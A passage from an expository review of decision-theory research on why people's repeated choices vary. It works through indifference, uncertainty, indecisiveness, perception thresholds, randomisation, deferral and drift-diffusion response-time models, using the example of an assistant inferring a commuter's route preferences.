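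It also assumes that strict preferences never form a cycle. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds incomplete and intransitive preferences together in the portfolio choices it examines, whereas the standard theories relax either completeness or transitivity and keep the other. If the commuter's preferences are intransitive, the broken tie no longer rules out indifference.

The distinction is worth the effort when an observer has to act on the conclusion. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a study of how to learn people's values from their choices between pairs of options, treats indifference as a sign of flexibility and conflict as a sign of moral difficulty. An assistant can pick freely for someone who is flexible but should be slower to pick for someone who is torn.

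### The small-improvement test

The comparison with the detour is a version of the small-improvement test, which comes from a philosophical argument about value. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the accountant would make accounting better. If the raise doesn't make it better, the two careers were not equal. Chang concludes that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, and calls such things "on a par".

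Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument cannot distinguish incomparable options from options for which it is merely vague whether one is better. Other philosophers dispute this. A more practical difficulty for an observer of choices is that ignorance can also lead someone to disregard a small improvement.

Suppose the city retimes the traffic lights on route B, cutting a few minutes from the trip, and the commuter knows it. If the routes were equally good before, any improvement is enough to make her prefer B, so she takes it every morning.

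The same is true in balanced ignorance, as in the freight train example, so the test cannot distinguish it from indifference. She still has a lot to learn in that case, because a traffic report would save her 9.5 minutes a trip if route B were one minute shorter.

The result changes if she has a private signal. In the uncertainty account of her seven-to-three split, a daily signal that is right 70 percent of the time points her to the route that is twenty minutes faster. If she starts from even odds, the route that it favours has an expected advantage of

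0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8 minutes.

On mornings when the signal favours B, she takes B anyway. On the other mornings she expects A to save her eight minutes, so a bonus on B of less than eight minutes changes none of her choices, and a larger one makes her take B every day. The table compares this account with others that start from the same split.

| Account | Mornings on A with no bonus | 1 minute off B | 5 minutes off B | 10 minutes off B |
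|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes, habit breaks the tie | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced ignorance without a signal, habit breaks the tie | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Private signal, 70% accurate, A faster by 20 minutes | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Softmax, β = 1, A better by 0.85 minutes | 70% | 46% | 2% | 0% |
| Softmax, β = 0.042, A better by 20 minutes | 70% | 69% | 65% | 60% |

An indecisive commuter could produce the same percentages as the one with a private signal. She might keep her old split after a bonus of one or five minutes and change it only when route B becomes clearly better. So if a small bonus makes no difference, the assistant can rule out exact indifference but can't conclude that she is indecisive, because she may have a reason to choose A that morning which the assistant can't see.

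A bonus can also mislead when it does settle the choice. If route B's travel time falls by ten minutes, the commuter with the private signal consistently takes B, even though A is still ten minutes faster and so the better choice.

A bonus gives the observer a scale, which makes it possible to distinguish the two softmax accounts that choice frequencies alone could not separate. If the observer knows that the noise is softmax, the bonus at which she splits her choices evenly equals route A's original advantage, which is 0.85 minutes in one account and twenty minutes in the other.

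Under the private-signal account, the bonus at which she switches instead measures how strongly she leans toward one route on a typical morning. If one route is faster by D minutes, with even odds on which, and her signal is right with probability q, she switches at (2q − 1) × D minutes. When the faster route changes from day to day, as with the freight train, she divides her mornings evenly whatever q is, so the split can't be used to estimate q. A switch at eight minutes is therefore consistent with a gap of twenty minutes and a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, with ten minutes and 90 percent, or with forty minutes and 60 percent. A perfect traffic report would save her six minutes in the first case, one in the second and sixteen in the third, so the bonus is a poor guide to how much she could still learn.

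### A third route between the other two

A different change to the menu can separate private signals from indecisiveness. In the uncertainty account, route A still takes 30 minutes and route B 50, but the menu now includes a route C that always takes 40. Given her signal, the commuter expects 36 minutes on the route it favours and 44 on the other.

When only A and C are open, she takes A if the signal favours it and C otherwise, so she takes C on 30 percent of mornings. When only B and C are open, she takes C on 70 percent of mornings. When all three are open, she never takes C, because the signal always favours either A or B and she expects the favoured one to beat C.

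Indecisiveness cannot explain this. She sometimes takes C over A and sometimes C over B, so the Condorcet axiom requires her to take C at least occasionally when all three are available. Any sure time between 36 and 44 minutes would give the same result.

Other explanations can also produce this pattern, however. Ok and Tserenjigmid give a similar example in which a person's tastes vary but the middle option is never her favourite. A commuter who wants speed on some mornings and scenery on others might always rank a fairly quick, fairly pretty route second, and so take it only when one of the other two is closed. Someone who usually takes her favourite but sometimes tries the second-best available option will likewise take her third choice only when one of the other two is missing. If a commuter sometimes takes route C when only two routes are open but never when all three are, the assistant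 can rule out indifference and indecisiveness. It needs other evidence, such as her response to a traffic report, to tell whether her choices reflect a signal about the routes or a change of taste.

Noise that differs between pairs is a further possibility. *Is Complexity the Problem?* gives the example of a buyer who easily chooses between two laptops that differ only in colour, but struggles when they differ in brand, operating system, speed and storage. In some of the models that *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tests, the chance of choosing x over y rises with

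[u(x) − u(y)] / c(x, y),

where c(x, y) can reflect how hard the two are to compare. Route B and route B with a detour differ only in time, so c is small and a minute settles the choice. Routes A and B may differ in time, scenery and stress, so c is large and the same minute hardly matters. The usual softmax rule has a single β for every pair and cannot represent this, and an observer who fits it may mistake a hard comparison for a close one.

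All of these tests also assume that her ranking stays the same when the menu changes. An experiment by Bouacida, an economist at Lancaster University, gives reason to doubt this. Bouacida tried to identify every option that a person would be willing to choose from a menu. Complete, transitive preferences could account for 40 percent of the observed choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences or for differences too small to notice did not raise the figure. Allowing choices to depend on the menu raised it to 96 percent. If rankings do change with the menu, an observer who compares choices across menus may be comparing different rankings. However, a model this flexible can fit many patterns of choice, so the 96 percent is weaker support for menu dependence than it looks. Bouacida also found that indifference was widespread, which counts against assuming that wavering usually means indecisiveness.

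### Differences too small to notice

The row of coffee cups, in which nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, goes back to Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Standard utility theory assumes that people can detect any difference in utility, however small. Luce instead let indifference be intransitive. In the simplest version, a person prefers x to y only if

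U(x) − U(y) > δ,

where δ is the smallest difference she notices. With a smaller difference, she chooses as if the options were equal.

Suppose three routes take 40, 42 and 44 minutes, and the commuter notices only differences of more than three minutes. She wavers between the 40- and 42-minute routes and between the 42- and 44-minute routes, but always takes the 40-minute route over the 44-minute one. With all three open, she takes either of the two faster routes. This is the broken tie again, with the 42-minute route as x. Eliaz and Ok's rule would classify her as indecisive between the 40- and 42-minute routes, although she has no difficulty comparing them and just doesn't notice the two-minute difference. A threshold also keeps small bonuses from changing her choices. If two routes both take 40 minutes, she will go on choosing as before until one of them becomes more than three minutes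 faster.

Some models do not try to separate these cases. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) describes people who can distinguish two options only if the options are far enough apart in a ranking, and treats closer options as "incomparable or indifferent". With repeated choices, an analyst can work out how such people randomise among options they cannot distinguish, but not whether they find those options incomparable or are indifferent among them.

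In the threshold Luce model, the commuter first discards every option that falls too far short of the best one available, then chooses among the rest by softmax. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that her choices fit an incomplete preference with a Luce threshold. The same choices also fit a complete ranking with some experimentation, so a threshold in her choices does not show whether the options within it differ in value to her.

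### How wide is the zone?

To measure how wide such a zone is, an experimenter needs options whose true values are known. Sean Duffy and John Smith use lines on a screen and pay people more for choosing longer ones. In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths* (2023), they collected 14,280 choices from 119 people between pairs of lines that differed by 1 to 40 pixels. People could look at only one line of a pair at a time. Accuracy rose gradually with the difference, with no sudden jump at which people began to notice it.

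Duffy and Smith also doubled the pay on half the trials. People spent longer on these trials and looked at the lines more often, but they did not choose the longer line more often. If their mistakes had come from not caring about a few cents, one would expect higher pay to reduce them. The mistakes seem more likely to come from a limit on what people could see, though Duffy and Smith allow that the extra money may have been too little to matter.

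A later experiment added a way to express indifference. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) showed 113 people twelve pairs of lines. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Each person saw each pair ten times. Five times they had to choose a line, and the other five times they could also let the computer flip a coin. Duffy and Smith told them that one line was always longer. If the computer drew a trial for payment, a one-pixel mistake cost 33 cents and a thirty-pixel mistake cost ten dollars.

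| Difference in pixels | Chose the longer line when forced to choose | Chose the coin flip when available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% |
| 5 | 69% | 15% |
| 11 | 85% | 11% |
| 30 | 99% | 2% |

At five pixels, people's choices split in almost the same proportions as the commuter's. They had a clear reason to prefer the longer line and knew that one line was longer, so they did not consider the options equal. Their choices varied mostly because they could not see which line was longer. Even the 50–50 split at one pixel, which Mosteller and Nogee would have counted as indifference, came mostly from uncertainty about the best option.

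The coin flips don't support a sharp threshold either. If a one-pixel difference lay inside a fixed zone of indifference, a person who used the coin flip for that pair should have used it every time, or at least often. Of the 113 people who used it, only one did so all five times. Across all pairs, there were 518 cases where a person chose the coin flip at least once for a given pair, and in only three of them the person chose it all five times. Duffy and Smith conclude that indifference is thick, meaning that it covers a range of differences, and random, meaning that the same person expresses it on one occasion and not on the next.

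"Indifference" does not describe these choices well, because everyone knew that one line paid more. Some people may have preferred the known odds of a coin flip to the unknown odds of their own eyesight, and those who were more averse to risk did choose the coin flip more often. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs About Imperfect Perception* reports a newer experiment by Smith and Duffy that included some pairs of equal lines and sometimes hid the odds of the computer's choice. People let the computer choose more often when they knew the odds, but still did so a considerable amount when they didn't. Their choices also varied a good deal when the lines were equal, much as they did when one line was better.

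In other settings, people may notice a difference and not mind it. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) reports a listening test in which people compared processed speech recordings and could report no preference. They preferred one recording in 68 percent of trials, slightly less often than they could tell two recordings apart. Similarly, a commuter may know that route A takes two minutes longer than route B and still be happy to take either.

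## Laboratory tests with repeated choices, randomising and deferral

Most experiments on inconsistent choice make people pick only one option each time, so they can show that a person switched but little about why. Several newer experiments also let people flip a coin, put off the decision or pick more than one option. Someone who is indifferent may use these alternatives differently from someone who is unsure or torn, especially when using them costs money.

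### The same question three times in a row

A person who changes her choice because her mood or information has changed should have little reason to do so when the same question is repeated a few seconds later. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested this on 80 students in Los Angeles. Each question offered two lotteries that paid tokens, worth five cents each, on the roll of a four-sided die. In one question, the first lottery paid 10 tokens on two faces and 90 on the other two, while the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56.

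The students first answered ten such questions four times each, with other questions in between and no warning that any would return. Later they answered seven of the ten three times in a row, and the instructions told them about the repetition. They got no feedback along the way. Only one randomly drawn round from these two parts counted for payment, because paying for every round would have given students a good reason to choose different lotteries to spread their risk.

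Ninety percent of the students switched at least once when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 percent did when they came in a row. Nearly all the switching happened on four questions that Agranov and Ortoleva had labelled "hard" because people in a pilot study had split about evenly on such questions and taken a long time over them. Sixty-one percent of the students switched in both cases, 23 percent switched only when the repetitions were far apart, and 6 percent never switched.

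The result also held in three short follow-ups, each of which asked one question three times in a row. Half of 26 students switched on the 10-or-90 question when it was worth ten times as much, with a top prize of $45. Among 47 students who chose between payments at different dates, 34 percent switched, as did 42 percent of 57 students who chose between an equal split of money and a larger but very unequal one.

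Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the switching was deliberate. They asked 52 switchers afterwards why they had switched when a question was repeated in a row. Two independent coders classed 41 of the answers as describing deliberate switching, mostly to hedge or diversify. Six switchers said they had changed their minds, and only one reported being indifferent.

This is weaker evidence against indifference than it seems, because a person can vary her choices on purpose when she doesn't mind which option she gets. One answer that the coders classed as deliberate, "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", could come from someone who is indifferent, unsure or torn. Agranov and Ortoleva also argue that indifference requires an exact tie and so should be rare, but this argument fails if people treat small differences as ties, as in Luce's model.

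Their case against changing moods and impressions as an explanation also assumes, as they acknowledge, that a person's impression of a lottery doesn't change from one screen to the next when she knows the question is the same. If it can change, she could switch her answer between consecutive repetitions without meaning to.

### What paying for a coin flip adds

In one of the four distant rounds of each question, the students could also have the computer flip a coin to choose between the two lotteries. The flip cost one token, or five cents, and 29 percent of the students paid for it at least once.

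Under expected utility theory, nobody should strictly prefer a coin flip between two options to both of the options themselves. The expected utility of the flip is the average of the two options' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. This holds whether the person is indifferent or unsure which option is better, because the coin gives no information about the options. The same reasoning applies to choosing one lottery twice and the other once in repeated choices. If one round is drawn at random for payment, those choices amount to a two-to-one gamble between the lotteries.

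However, a person who is torn between two ways of judging the options can gain from flipping a coin. Suppose the commuter values route A at 10 and route B at 4 if she considers only speed, and the reverse if she considers only scenery. She can't decide how to weigh the two, so she cautiously values each route by the standard that gives it the lower value, which is 4 for both. A coin flip between them is worth 7 by either standard, so she would pay up to 3 to flip the coin rather than choose a route. Agranov and Ortoleva use a model of this type, by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, in which a person is torn between several attitudes to risk. Each attitude implies a sum of money that is as good as a given lottery, and the person values the lottery at the smallest of these sums.

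The opposite price, which is what the commuter would pay to pick her own route rather than have the assistant pick it by coin flip, is also informative. In the earlier example with a private signal, she expects 36 minutes on the route the signal favours and 44 on the other. A coin flip would give her 40 on average, so her own choice is worth four minutes to her. The table treats one minute as one unit of value.

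| Account | Most she would pay for a coin flip | Most she would pay to avoid one |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced ignorance without a signal | 0 | 0 |
| Private signal, 70% accurate, gap of 20 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| Torn between speed and scenery | 3 | 0 |

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither player gets anything. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, describe a study by Ong and Qiu (2023) in which responders could name a probability of accepting each offer. Of these responders, 87 percent chose to randomise at least once, and many were willing to pay to do so. Uncertainty about the outcomes can't explain this, because a responder knows exactly what each player will get if she accepts and if she rejects. Ordinary indifference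 can't explain it either, because an indifferent responder would pick either answer rather than pay to randomise. A more plausible explanation is that she wants the money but also wants to punish a stingy offer.

Shi and colleagues (2024) let people choose between having a free coin flip decide between two options and paying a small fee to pick one themselves. 78 percent took the free flip at least once, and the researchers concluded that these people had no clear preference. But as the table shows, someone in balanced ignorance would also refuse to pay the fee. The procedure also built new pairs of options around each person's earlier answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that this moved the pairs closer and closer to a tie.

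Paying for a coin flip doesn't prove that a person likes the mixture itself. She may pay because five cents is a low price for avoiding the effort of deciding or the responsibility for a bad result. Refusing to pay shows even less, because someone who wants to randomise can do it in her head for free.

### Do people switch because the options are close?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when an experiment makes the possibility obvious, though they note that warning people about repeated questions may suggest that the experimenter expects varied answers. They argue that in the ordinary case, where nobody mentions repetition, people switch mainly because the options are close in value and the brain computes values with some noise, not because they like to randomise.

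In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the two lotteries in each "easy" question differ by 15 to 60 tokens in expected value, and those in each "hard" question differ by at most 7.25. No question has a difference between 7.25 and 15 tokens. The labels therefore separate close pairs from distant ones, and in a statistical analysis that includes the labels, the size of the difference will explain little beyond what the labels already explain.

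To fill the gap, the researchers gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, including seven from the original experiment. Each pair appeared four times in a scrambled order. They estimated each student's attitude to risk from 20 other pairs, so that the choices they wanted to explain did not also determine the utilities. The students switched on about half of the hard pairs, 16 percent of the new pairs and 1.5 percent of the easy ones, and they switched more when the estimated utilities were closer together.

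The same students then saw each pair once more and could choose a mixture of the two lotteries for free. They picked one of five urns, which gave them the first lottery with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Four repeated choices can produce the same five shares, so each student's repeated choices can be compared with the mixture they picked. In the table, each combination of a student and a pair counts once.

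| Earlier choices | Then picked one lottery for certain | Then chose a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Same lottery all four times | 2,514 | 581 |
| Switched at least once | 352 | 364 |

If the students had switched because they wanted a mixture, they should have taken one when it was free. They turned it down in 49 percent of the cases where they had switched. In 61 percent of the cases where they chose a mixture, they had never switched. The chosen mixture exactly matched the shares in their earlier choices in only 15 percent of cases.

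Even people who randomise perfectly will often fail to match their chosen mixture exactly. Someone who wants even odds and flips a mental coin each time will pick each lottery exactly twice in four rounds only 37.5 percent of the time. For the mixtures that the students chose, perfect randomisers would have matched in about 41 percent of cases. Since 15 percent is far below that, the conclusion still holds. Deliberate mixing could still explain some of the switching, because about half the switches came from people who later asked for a mixture.

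Two online experiments suggest that people sometimes want a coin flip, but not often. In one, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved all the prizes for 225 people, which brings the options closer together, and use of a free coin rose from 4.7 to 5.5 percent of choices. In the other, 221 people used a coin in 12 percent of choices when it was free and in 4.5 percent when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and three quarters of them never paid for one. People who switched more often in ordinary repeated choices were not noticeably keener on the coin.

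If closeness is the main cause, the assistant's problem is less serious, because wavering between nearly equal routes does the commuter little harm. But closeness can't be sufficient, because people rarely switch between close options when one is plainly better. One of Agranov and Ortoleva's questions offered 17 tokens for certain or a lottery that paid 17 on two faces of a four-sided die and 18 on the other two. The average difference is half a token, or 2.5 cents, but no more than 6 percent of the students switched. In Zurich, 4 of 103 students switched between a certain 98 and a certain 103.

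If people switched because they didn't care about a few cents, they should have switched here. They apparently cared enough to take the better lottery when they could see which one it was. This counts against indifference as a general explanation and suggests that people switch because they have trouble telling which option is better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a problem for models that add noise directly to each option's utility, such as the softmax rule. Models that put the noise in a person's taste for risk fit it better, because people prefer 103 to 98 whatever their taste for risk.

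Their regressions are also consistent with difficulty having an effect separate from closeness in utility. On the seven borrowed pairs, the estimated difference in utility explains 8 percent of the variation in consistency. Adding indicators for the hard pairs and for the pair with a plainly better lottery raises this to 25 percent. The utility estimates may be too rough to show how close the options are, or hard pairs may share some other feature that affects consistency.

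### Conflict between attributes

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, propose that people switch when the features that catch their attention favour different options. They repeated the Los Angeles design with 109 students in Rome and ten new pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery has the higher expected value, 17.5 against 15, but the second has twice the chance of the top prize of 30. A student who looks at the average will favour the first lottery, and one who looks at the top prize will favour the second.

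Manghi and colleagues count a pair as conflicted when the expected value, the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize don't all favour the same option. Conflict multiplied by about 2.4 the odds that a student departed from her first choice, whereas the "hard" label made no reliable difference. They conclude that people randomise strategically, so that they sometimes try for the top prize, and that neither difficulty nor closeness in expected value explains the switching.

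Their evidence on closeness is mixed. In their first regression, the gap in expected value has no effect. In the later ones, which include conflict, the students switch significantly more when the expected values are close. In one of these, each extra unit of the gap cuts the odds of switching by about a fifth. That agrees with Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, though the conclusion stated in the text is the opposite.

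The test of difficulty is also weaker than it looks because the pairs labelled easy were barely easier than the hard ones, so the label couldn't be expected to predict much. When the repetitions were far apart, about 34 percent of choices on the easy pairs differed from the student's first choice, compared with 38 percent on the hard pairs. In Los Angeles, by contrast, only 3 percent of the students ever switched on an easy question. One of the easy pairs in Rome had two lotteries with the same expected value.

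It is also hard to establish from these data that students were going for the big prize. The analysis tests whether a choice that differs from a student's first one tends to be the lottery with the better chance of the top prize. If most students start with the safer lottery, their later switches will be towards the riskier one, whatever the reason. Conflict varies only across the seven pairs in which neither lottery is plainly better, so another difference between those pairs could be responsible for its apparent effect.

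Still, the two explanations are compatible. When one lottery is better on some features and worse on others, its advantages and disadvantages partly cancel, which tends to make the pair close in value as well as hard to judge. The choice between 98 and 103 involves a small difference in value and no conflict, and almost nobody switches. Measuring how much conflict adds to switching would require many pairs with the same difference in value but different amounts of conflict. If conflict matters, that would favour indecisiveness, or uncertainty about one's own tastes, over indifference.

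### Paying to put off the decision

Forcing people to choose can make their choices inconsistent. Suppose the commuter can't rank three routes and has to choose from each pair. If she picks at random, her choices will form a cycle one time in four, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If she faces the same pair twice, she will contradict herself half the time. An observer would conclude that her preferences are unstable, when she has no preference among the routes. If she is allowed not to choose, the contradictions disappear because she no longer has to pick at random.

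Dohmen and Gerasimou trace this idea to Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and cite three experiments in which people who were free not to choose were significantly more consistent than people who had to choose. People presumably decline the choices they find hardest, so consistency should improve somewhat whatever their reason for declining. Higher consistency therefore doesn't establish that they were indecisive, since they might have been unsure or tired of thinking.

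In their own experiment, they showed 308 people in Scotland and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, without feedback. At any menu, all of them could answer "I'm not choosing now", though they learned nothing new by waiting. If they did and the computer drew that menu for payment, they had to choose at the end and lost 50 pence or cents.

An indifferent person has no reason to pay to defer, since she can pick either option at once and be just as happy. In each round, 15 or 16 percent of the people deferred at least once, and this share didn't fall with practice. About 40 percent of all deferrals came from a single pair of lotteries, with awkward probabilities such as 62.5 and 17.5 percent. This pair was made by halving every chance of winning in a simpler pair, so someone who follows expected utility theory should rank the lotteries the same way in both pairs. People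 deferred on the halved pair more than three times as often as on the simpler one, and twenty people deferred on it all five times.

That pattern could come from indecisiveness or equally from people not wanting to do the arithmetic for a smaller prize. Each menu had a 1-in-75 chance of counting, so deferring had an expected cost of less than a penny, and in the other 74 cases the person never had to decide.

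Deferral also explains little of the inconsistency in this experiment. People deferred in only 2 percent of their decisions, but on the nine menus with two lotteries, their first-round and last-round choices differed about 18 percent of the time. Most of the switching came from people who did not defer, although they could have done so for almost nothing.

Some of the switching seems to have come from uncertainty that thinking could reduce. The share of people whose choices fitted a single strict ranking of the lotteries rose from 34 percent in the first round to 57.5 percent in the last. Indifference alone would have left no mistakes to correct, though indifferent people might also have settled into a habit to save effort. At the end, Dohmen and Gerasimou showed people the pairs on which they had reversed themselves and asked which lottery they preferred now. In 71 percent of cases, people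 picked the one they had chosen most recently. Only 3.5 percent of the answers were "I don't know", but people could not answer that the two were equally good.

Indifference fits other people's choices well. Dohmen and Gerasimou pooled the five rounds and treated every lottery that a person had ever picked from a menu as one of her best options there. Each of 80 people then made choices that all fitted a single ranking, and 46 of these rankings contained at least one tie. The choices of 53 people met the stricter requirements of expected utility theory, and 21 of these people had ties. So roughly half of the consistently rational people revealed an indifference, and an analysis that allowed only strict preferences would have classed them as irrational.

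This partly answers Davidson and Marschak's warning about reading every reversal as indifference, because the ties have to be consistent across menus, and for about three quarters of the people they were not. But indifference isn't the only possible explanation for those who passed. The choices of 65 of these 80 people also met the conditions that Dohmen and Gerasimou checked for random utility, in which a person has a strict ranking at every moment and the ranking changes from one occasion to the next.

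### Choosing several options at once

An experimenter who lets people report ties does not have to infer them from reversals. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave 138 students 50 menus of two, three or four items, drawn from a set of six pairs of gift cards for local shops and cafés. Each pair was worth £20, and the students could select as many pairs from a menu as they liked.

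The payment rules were meant to make students select honestly. At the end, the computer drew one menu. A student who had selected every item on it received one at random, plus £2.40. A student who had selected only some of the items made a final choice, and kept the £2.40 if she chose an item she had selected before, but only £1.20 otherwise.

Each of 100 students made choices that came reasonably close to a single ranking, in that removing at most 15 of the student's 50 choices made the rest fit perfectly. For 83 of these students, the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie. Gerasimou takes this to suggest that indifference is common among people who choose rationally, and that experiments allowing only a single choice will miss it.

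However, the rules discourage someone with a favourite only from selecting everything, because she may then get the wrong item. She can select all but one without penalty and keep those options open until the end. A student who isn't sure whether she will want the bookshop or the restaurant should therefore select both from a menu of three, just as an indifferent student might.

Some students seem to have done this. They selected both items on 16 percent of two-item menus, where doing so meant accepting a random draw, and exactly two items on 47 percent of three-item menus. Fixed rankings with ties can't produce both numbers if people always select exactly their best items. Every set of three items contains three pairs, so a tie rate of 16 percent implies an average of 0.49 tied pairs per set. Students selected all three items on 6.6 percent of three-item menus, which accounts for 0.20 of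 that average because each such set contains three ties. That leaves 0.29, so the best two items can be tied, with the third one worse, in at most 29 percent of sets. The other selections of two items, on at least 18 percent of three-item menus, must have another explanation, such as uncertainty about the final choice. Students who selected more items were also less consistent overall, and Gerasimou suggests that some of them may have lacked clear preferences.

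Selecting both items from a menu of two is better evidence, because the person choosing gives up control over the result. An assistant could offer the commuter the same option with a button marked "either is fine". If she presses it, she probably has no strong private signal that morning and no strong wish to decide for herself. But she would press it just as readily in the freight train example, where a traffic report would still help her.

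## Response times and reported confidence

Suppose the assistant now shows the commuter both routes on a screen each morning and times how long she takes to tap one. People generally decide faster when the options differ more. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace this pattern to experiments on perception and note that it appears even when people judge which of two numbers is larger. The assistant might therefore be able to tell from her response times whether the routes are nearly tied or differ a lot in a way that she can't see clearly, which it could not tell from choice frequencies.

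### Evidence that builds up over time

The usual model of decision times is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists first applied to perception. In this model the commuter keeps a running tally of evidence. It starts at zero, rises when something favours route A and falls when something favours route B. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, write the tally at time t as

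Z(t) = δt + αW(t).

The drift δ is the average rate at which evidence for A builds up, and it is negative if B is better. W(t) is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, and α sets the size of its swings. The commuter chooses A as soon as the tally reaches an upper boundary, +b, and B as soon as it reaches −b. A high boundary means she wants a lot of evidence before she chooses.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, derive the choice probability and the mean decision time for α = 1. Rescaling the tally gives the general formulas:

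P(A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2δb/α²)],

mean time = (b/δ) × tanh(δb/α²).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. If the drift equals the difference in value, the first formula is the softmax rule with β = 2b/α². A low β can therefore come from noisy evidence or from hasty decisions (a low boundary).

The table shows four cases, all with b = 4.24.

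| Case | Drift δ | Noise α² | Share of A | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, little noise | 0.1 | 1 | 70% | 17 |
| Large difference, much noise | 1 | 10 | 70% | 1.7 |
| Exact tie, little noise | 0 | 1 | 50% | 18 |
| Exact tie, much noise | 0 | 10 | 50% | 1.8 |

The near-tie and the large difference both produce a seven-to-three split, but the near-tie takes ten times as long. With a small drift and little noise, the tally stays near zero for a long time, whereas strong noise soon carries it to a boundary. The assistant can't simply read slow choices as ties and fast ones as clear preferences, because with a lot of noise even an exact tie takes only 1.8 units of time.

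Combining choices with response times solves this. If each choice of A scores +1 and each choice of B scores −1, a seven-to-three split averages 0.4. Dividing the average score by the mean time gives δ/b, because the noise cancels out. This ratio is 0.024 for the near-tie and 0.24 for the large difference. If the boundary is the same in both cases, the drift is ten times larger for the large difference.

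The inference depends on that condition. A hastier commuter might have δ = 0.1, α² = 0.1 and b = 0.424. The routes are nearly tied for her, yet she also takes A 70 percent of the time and needs 1.7 units of time on average. Her whole distribution of decision times matches the case with the large difference, because dividing δ, α and b by ten only changes the units of the tally. We therefore couldn't tell the two commuters apart from timing data on this one pair, however much we had.

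Assuming a fixed boundary may be reasonable when the same person makes similar choices on the same screen, but not when comparing two people, or a rushed Monday with a free Sunday. Even with a fixed boundary, the assistant learns only the relative sizes of the drifts. To convert them into minutes, it would need a reference point, such as her choices between two versions of route A that she knows differ by five minutes.

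### When long deliberation points to a near-tie

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) examines whether a sensible person would keep the same boundary however long she had already been thinking. It treats this as a problem of when to stop gathering evidence, in which the decision-maker weighs the time spent on further thought against the chance of choosing better.

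A constant boundary is optimal for someone who knows how much the options differ but not which is better. On the mornings with the freight train, for example, the commuter knows that one route is twenty minutes faster. If her tally is back at zero after a long time, she concludes that the evidence has been noise, and her beliefs are the same as when she started.

People usually don't know the size of the difference either, so a balanced tally is evidence that the difference is small. Suppose that, before thinking, the commuter's beliefs about the difference follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that α = 1. If the tally is zero at time t, her best guess is still no difference, but her standard deviation has shrunk to 1/√(1 + t), which is 0.71 at t = 1 and 0.1 at t = 99. Her expected gain from learning which option is better is half the expected size of the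 difference, so it falls from 0.28 to 0.04 between those times. If she had known from the start that the difference was one unit, but not which option was better, the expected gain would be 0.5 at both times.

A person who starts out uncertain can come to believe she is nearly indifferent just because she has thought for a long time without a winner emerging. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the lead in expected utility at which she should stop shrinks steadily to zero. The boundary for her tally of evidence may rise at first, but it also goes to zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time she has spent deciding. Both go to zero because new evidence changes her beliefs less and less, and because the options are probably about equally good if she still hasn't decided after a long time.

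Their theorem on speed and accuracy lets an observer infer how the unseen boundary changes over time from how accuracy varies with response time. For a fixed pair of options, slower choices are less accurate if the boundary falls over time, more accurate if it rises, and equally accurate if it is constant. This is because, when the tally reaches a boundary at time t, the odds that it is the correct one are exp(2δb(t)/α²). In the near-tie above, a choice made when b is 4.24 is right 70 percent of the time, and one made after b has fallen to half of that is right 60 percent of the time. If an experimenter instead interrupted the commuter at random moments, later choices would be more accurate, because the commuter would have collected more evidence.

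When an observer pools many different pairs, slow choices are less accurate partly because they come disproportionately from pairs whose options are close in value. Fudenberg and colleagues show that average accuracy never rises with decision time if the person stops deliberating optimally and her initial beliefs match the range of choices she faces.

Fudenberg and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. Afterwards the participants had to stay for half an hour and eat what they had picked in one randomly drawn choice. Fudenberg and colleagues took the difference in ratings as the drift and estimated a boundary of the form 1/(g + ht), which is constant if h is zero. For 36 of the 39 people, h differed significantly from zero. This boundary also fitted 30 of them better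 than one that declines exponentially.

A direct comparison of decision times is less conclusive. Only 12 people took significantly different times over correct and incorrect choices, although all 12 were faster when correct. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that the others made too few mistakes for the difference to be detected. Some of the apparent mistakes may also not be mistakes, since a person who picks the food she rated lower may have rated it carelessly.

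A later experiment by Bhui avoids that doubt. People judged whether more dots on a screen were moving left or right, and their pay rose with the number of dots moving in the direction they chose. The experimenter therefore knew both the right answer and the stakes. Quicker decisions were again more accurate.

However, a falling boundary doesn't prove that people infer a near-tie from their own hesitation. Fudenberg and colleagues also show that any finite boundary is optimal for some pattern of costs over time. A commuter who grows impatient could lower her boundary even if she knew that twenty minutes were at stake.

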